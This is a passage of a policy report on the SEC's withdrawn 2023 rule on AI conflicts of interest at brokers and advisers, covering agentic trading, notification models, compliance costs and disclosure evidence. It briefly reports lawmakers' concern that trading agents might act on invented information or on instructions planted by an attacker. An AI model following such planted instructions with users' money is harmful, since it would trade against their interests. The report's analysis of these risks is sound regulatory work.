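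Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents investors, published a more critical account in December. *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors’ AI Use* (2025) presents the withdrawal as a turn from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. It is unreliable on details, and dates the withdrawal to September, perhaps because the regulatory agenda listing the rule as withdrawn appeared in the Federal Register that month. It also describes the rule as the natural result of Gensler's fear of a financial crisis, though the rule did not address that risk. Its closing evidence is a warning from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about AI-enabled fraud, which is also a different problem. The firm did not say that investors had been harmed, and concluded that only time would show whether the new approach worked.

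### The House Democrats' letter of June 2026

The most specific call to return to the subject came a year after the withdrawal, when seven House Democrats wrote to Atkins on June 23, 2026, with copies to Peirce and Uyeda. They wrote because retail brokerages had begun letting customers connect other companies' AI agents to their accounts to make investment decisions and trade stocks. Three of the seven, Bill Foster, Brad Sherman and Stephen Lynch, were the senior Democrats on the subcommittees for financial institutions, capital markets, and digital assets and AI.

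The representatives were most concerned about who would be responsible when something went wrong. The brokerages' disclaimers stated that the firms did not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents, and might not guarantee that their output was accurate or suitable. The disclaimers also warned that agents could misread instructions or behave unexpectedly. The agents' developers had operated largely outside securities regulation. Peirce had said that firms remain responsible for their AI agents, but here the customer chooses an agent made by another company. The representatives also saw signs that trading by agents could spread from stocks to options, cryptocurrency, futures and event contracts, which pay out depending on whether something happens.

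They raised the problem of conflicts in a new form, since the data used to train a model may favor certain companies, sectors or investment products, and the model's output is hard to reproduce or audit. They also worried about Gensler's other concern, that agents trained on similar data would trade in the same direction and make markets more volatile. They wrote that the 2023 proposal offered "valuable insight" into these challenges and the SEC's authority, and encouraged the Commission to revisit the issues the proposal had raised.

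They did not ask the SEC to propose the same rule again, and that rule would have been a poor fit for agents that customers bring themselves. Such an agent probably would not have counted as the broker's technology. A bias that benefits only the agent's developer, or only a company that features heavily in the agent's training data, would not have met the rule's definition of a conflict.

The representatives ended the letter with 13 questions and requested answers by July 31, 2026. The most important question for brokers was whether a customer's use of an outside agent limits or removes any of the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest. The most important for developers was when an agent or the company behind it must register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether either must act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts. The representatives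 also asked whether the SEC had given any brokerage or developer formal approval or guidance before agentic trading began, and whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on invented information or on instructions planted by an attacker. Their last question was whether the SEC's existing powers were sufficient or Congress needed to legislate.

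## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Peirce and the rule's supporters had already disagreed in 2023 about the House Democrats' last question, whether the SEC's existing powers were sufficient. A trading app's notifications are a good test, because a small difference in wording can change which duties apply.

### One notification under different rules

Suppose a brokerage app can send a customer one notification this afternoon. A model predicts that an alert about a volatile stock will bring the firm 40 cents in trading revenue, and that a reminder to add money to an index fund will bring 2 cents. The firm has set the app to send whichever message has the higher expected revenue, so it sends the stock alert. The customer pays no commission, but the wholesaler, the trading company that executes the order, pays the firm.

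If the alert is a recommendation, Peirce's claim of duplication is mostly right, because Regulation Best Interest already applies. Disclosing that the firm earns money when customers trade might satisfy the regulation's disclosure requirement, but it would not excuse recommending a stock that was bad for this customer. A firm that picked the stock only to earn the 40 cents would have trouble defending itself, whether the choice came from a person or a model.

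But the alert may well not be a recommendation if it reports only that the stock has moved 8% since the morning. The SEC's 2023 proposal listed several kinds of contact that the industry and its regulators have generally not treated as recommendations, including research pages and emailed news about stocks on a customer's watch list. Brokers must still follow the antifraud rules and FINRA's rules on fair dealing and communications with the public when they send these. An accurate alert probably doesn't break any of those rules just because a model chose it for the revenue it would bring in. An enforcement lawyer could try to use FINRA's broad requirement that brokers observe "just and equitable principles of trade", but that requirement gives firms little guidance on what their models may optimize for.

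Robinhood, a leading trading app, supplied some of the best evidence against the duplication argument. In a 2021 letter that the SEC quoted, the company wrote that the Commission had explicitly said Regulation Best Interest does not apply to a self-directed business like its own. That claim is too broad, since the regulation applies whenever a broker makes a recommendation. But Robinhood evidently did not think the regulation governed most of what it did.

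An investment adviser that sent the same alert would be more constrained, because its fiduciary duty applies whether or not the alert is a recommendation.

Under the 2023 proposal, the firm would have had a conflict to examine however the alert was worded, because the model used the firm's revenue as an input. The firm might have compared the alerts the model chose with and without the revenue figure. If the model favored profitable alerts over others that were as good or better for customers, the firm would have had to fix it before launch. It could have deleted the revenue figure or given the customer's costs and risks enough weight to outweigh it. Replacing expected revenue with the expected number of trades would not have been enough, because the SEC wrote in a footnote that using a proxy does not remove a conflict.

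Deciding whose interest came first would have been the harder step. Another of the SEC's examples was a program that tells investors to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning assets. The SEC thought a firm could reasonably conclude that this message did not put its own interest first, if it was mainly meant to stop investors from overreacting. A firm could defend many prompts this way, so although the proposal would have closed the gap in coverage, it might have constrained apps less than either side supposed.

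### Whether the SEC could regulate the notification at all

The SEC relied on the Dodd-Frank power that the law professors had defended, which covers conflicts of interest that the Commission "deems contrary to the public interest and the protection of investors". That phrase does not limit the power to recommendations. This is the supporters' best textual answer to the opponents' argument about where Congress had placed the power in the statute.

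In June 2024, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which the law professors had expected to be hostile, struck down the SEC's rules for private fund advisers in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*. It read the Dodd-Frank section as protecting retail customers, not investors in private funds. That reasoning would have endangered the adviser half of the 2023 proposal, which also protected institutions and private fund investors. The broker half was safer from this objection because it protected only individuals investing for personal or household purposes. The decision did not settle whether the SEC may regulate a broker's notification that recommends nothing, and the SEC withdrew the proposal before anyone could challenge it in court.

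### Whether disclosure works on software that adapts

In its 2021 letter, Robinhood also made the standard argument that investors can navigate conflicts if firms disclose them adequately. This is plausible for some conflicts that involve software. Schwab could have explained its robo-adviser's cash holdings in two sentences, and the SEC's case against Schwab was mainly about its failure to explain them.

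A notification model is harder to describe, but it is still possible. The firm in the example could truthfully tell customers that it chooses alerts by how much revenue they are likely to produce. Customers would then know the model's objective, though not what it had learned about each of them. The SEC objected that knowing this may not help much, because prompts can work on habit and impulse even when customers are informed.

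The SEC did consider a disclosure remedy. Firms would have given investors a standard form listing the technologies they used, with a brief explanation of how each worked, the data and outside vendors involved, and any conflicts of interest. The SEC accepted that this could make firms easier to compare, but worried that investors would either ignore the form or overreact to it and give up valuable advice.

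For the second danger, it cited a 2004 controlled experiment by James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo for the Federal Trade Commission. When mortgage customers saw how much a broker would earn, more of them chose expensive loans, and they became biased against brokers' loans even when those were cheaper. This is good evidence that disclosing a conflict can leave people worse off. But the experiment concerned a single large, deliberate purchase and a broker payment that could be stated in dollars. It did not test whether a warning changes how people respond to frequent notifications. A regulator could also take the results as a reason to design better disclosures, which would suit Peirce's position.

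There is better evidence that prompts themselves affect trading. Securities regulators in Ontario and the UK have run experiments on simulated trading apps, in which features such as points, prize draws and notifications led people to trade more. Because the regulators assigned the features at random, these results are stronger evidence than the UK survey linking apps to signs of problem gambling. But everyone in a group saw the same fixed features, so the experiments do not show how much more trading a model could prompt by learning which message works on which person. Simulated trading is also a weak guide to what people do with their savings.

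The SEC also heard from investors, including a professional game designer who wrote that trading apps had drawn them from value investing into day trading and speculation. A law school clinic at Pace University reported that many people it surveyed believed app features had influenced their decisions. People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample, so such accounts cannot show how many customers the apps affect.

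Brokers probably hold the most useful data. SEC staff had observed that firms analyze how well particular features and marketing practices influence retail investors. A firm that already runs such tests could show half its customers a plain disclosure and compare how the two halves respond to the next alert. The results would do more to settle this dispute than more comment letters would.

### Whether the breadth was a mistake

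The SEC deliberately made the definition broad, though Uyeda ridiculed its breadth and NASAA thought it unintended. The SEC wrote that the definition would include relatively simple tools as well as sophisticated ones, so that it would not go out of date as technology changed.

The SEC thought checking a simple tool would be cheap. Its cost estimates divided the work into three steps:

| Step | Simple technology: first hours, then hours per year | Complex technology: first hours, then hours per year |
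|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the technology and identify conflicts | 10, then 5 | 100, then 50 |
| Determine which conflicts need fixing | 5, then 2.5 | 50, then 25 |
| Eliminate or neutralize them | 10, then 5 | 200, then 100 |
| Total | 25, then 12.5 | 350, then 175 |
| Cost per firm | $11,150, then $5,575 | $156,100, then $78,050 |

The SEC applied the simple estimate to 16,182 firms and the complex one to 1,798, a tenth of the total. For the whole industry, this comes to about $461 million initially and $231 million a year afterwards. A note to the same table gives 17,719 simple firms instead of 16,182, apparently because it counts the advisers with complex technology in both groups.

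The larger problem is that these hours leave out most of the paperwork. The SEC separately estimated that a firm would spend $14,610 a year on policies and procedures, $18,955 on written descriptions of its technology, $2,230 on the annual review and $7,622 on records. The total is about $43,400 a year, nearly eight times the yearly cost of checking simple technology. A small firm might pay less, because some of the work may overlap and the SEC's economic analysis gives only one figure for each task. Even so, a firm with a few spreadsheets would have paid mainly to document tools that posed no problem, and Peirce had good reason to doubt that 25 hours was its full burden.

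The SEC could have written a narrower rule. Its proposal described an alternative that would have covered only brokers' interactions that are not recommendations, the gap Uyeda said a narrower proposal could address. This alternative would have covered the revenue-driven stock alert but not the spreadsheet that helps a broker or an adviser recommend a mix of assets. The SEC objected that investors would lose the benefit of testing when firms gave advice or recommendations, and that brokers would face more detailed duties for a notification than for a recommendation. The second result would have been odd but tolerable, because a broker who makes a recommendation already has to act in the customer's best interest.

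Another alternative would have exempted technology that draws on very large datasets, such as a chatbot trained on much of the internet, if the firm had no reason to think the data favored it. The SEC feared that firms would then avoid testing so that they wouldn't find conflicts. But it also conceded that a firm might have "no practical or financially viable way" to show that a harmless system was free of conflicts, and that investors would then lose a useful tool.

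Better drafting could not have removed that problem. The SEC could have excluded spreadsheets with a sentence or two, as NASAA's suggestion shows. But a rule that makes a firm prove that an opaque model is harmless will keep some harmless models off the market. Better Markets was willing to accept that loss and Peirce was not. The loss would probably be larger now than in 2023, because more firms use language software, which the SEC counted among the complex technologies.

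There was also a dispute about how the SEC could have moved to a narrower version. Courts let an agency adopt a final rule that differs from its proposal if the change is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the public could have anticipated it. The SEC might have argued that describing the alternatives gave enough notice. Uyeda (2023) objected to that practice in advance because he did not think a vague request for comment, or a passing discussion in the economic analysis, told the public what the final rule might be.

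### Existing law since June 2025

The SEC set up an AI task force in August 2025, two months after the withdrawal. Its job is to bring AI into the agency's own work, so it does not replace a rule on how brokers use AI with customers. It could help indirectly if it gives examiners better tools for studying firms' software.

Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division responsible for investment advisers and funds, spoke about AI to the Investment Company Institute on February 3, 2026. *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue* (Tunstall, 2026) reports that Daly previewed no new rules and invited firms to say where existing law was holding back responsible uses of AI. He said firms' adoption remained "uneven and often tentative", and that the barrier they mentioned most often was the risk of enforcement or litigation.

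Firms were therefore still nervous almost eight months after the SEC dropped the proposal. Peirce could take this as a sign that existing duties restrain firms to some extent, while NASAA could cite it to support its view that firms need a clear rule in advance because general duties leave them unsure what is allowed. It at least suggests that the 2023 proposal was not the only thing discouraging firms from using AI.

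Daly also suggested that a fund might offer investors an AI agent trained on its offering documents. As Tunstall describes it, the agent could answer questions in plain English about fees, strategy, withdrawals and conflicts of interest. This would improve on a long document that few people read, and it bears on the dispute over disclosure because an investor could ask about a conflict when it became relevant. But the fund would control the software that explains its own conflicts. Daly acknowledged questions about whether such an agent would count as marketing or have to register as an investment adviser, and how the SEC would supervise it. He called these problems solvable but did not say how he would solve them.

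The SEC's rulemaking agenda for 2026 has other priorities. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* highlights plans to reduce disclosure of executive pay, possible changes to brokers' recordkeeping, and work on crypto. The recordkeeping changes could matter for AI, because an examiner who wants to know why an app sent a particular alert needs to know what the model was optimizing for that day. The records that the 2023 proposal would have required might have shown this.

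SEC staff reported in November 2021 that nearly all the robo-advisers they had examined received a deficiency letter, often over compliance policies and testing, according to the SEC's proposal. So the SEC already had rules it could enforce against automated advice, and firms were not following them well. This partly supports Peirce, since new testing duties do little for investors if firms neglect the duties they already have, but it also weakens any assumption that existing duties are enough.

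The SEC could also point to a campaign against advisers who put clients in expensive versions of mutual funds when cheaper versions were available. By March 2019, 79 advisers had reported themselves and agreed to pay investors more than $125 million in total. Existing law worked on a large scale in those cases, but anyone could find the conflict by comparing two fees. Finding a conflict in a notification model would require access to the model's objective and to test results that the firm may never have produced.

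For that reason, a small number of enforcement cases over AI conflicts would not show that the conflicts are rare. Cases against firms that lied about using AI, known as "AI washing", would not show that existing law is working, even if there were many of them. They are ordinary fraud cases, in which the SEC has to prove only that a firm's claims about its technology were false or misleading. The Schwab case is more relevant, but it involved a cash allocation that people had set in advance, not one that a model had learned.

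Agentic trading has since made the question more pressing. On July 27, four days before the SEC's deadline to answer House Democrats' questions, Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) connected those questions to Robinhood's new AI trading tools. The "SEC inquiry" in its headline refers to members of Congress questioning the SEC, not to the SEC investigating a broker.

The notification example shows why their question about brokers' duties is difficult. If a customer's software agent reads the stock alert and buys the shares, the broker may not have recommended anything, and the customer may never have seen the alert. The broker still collects its 40 cents. Regulation Best Interest protects a customer who receives a recommendation, but it is unclear how much protection remains when software receives the prompt and makes the decision.
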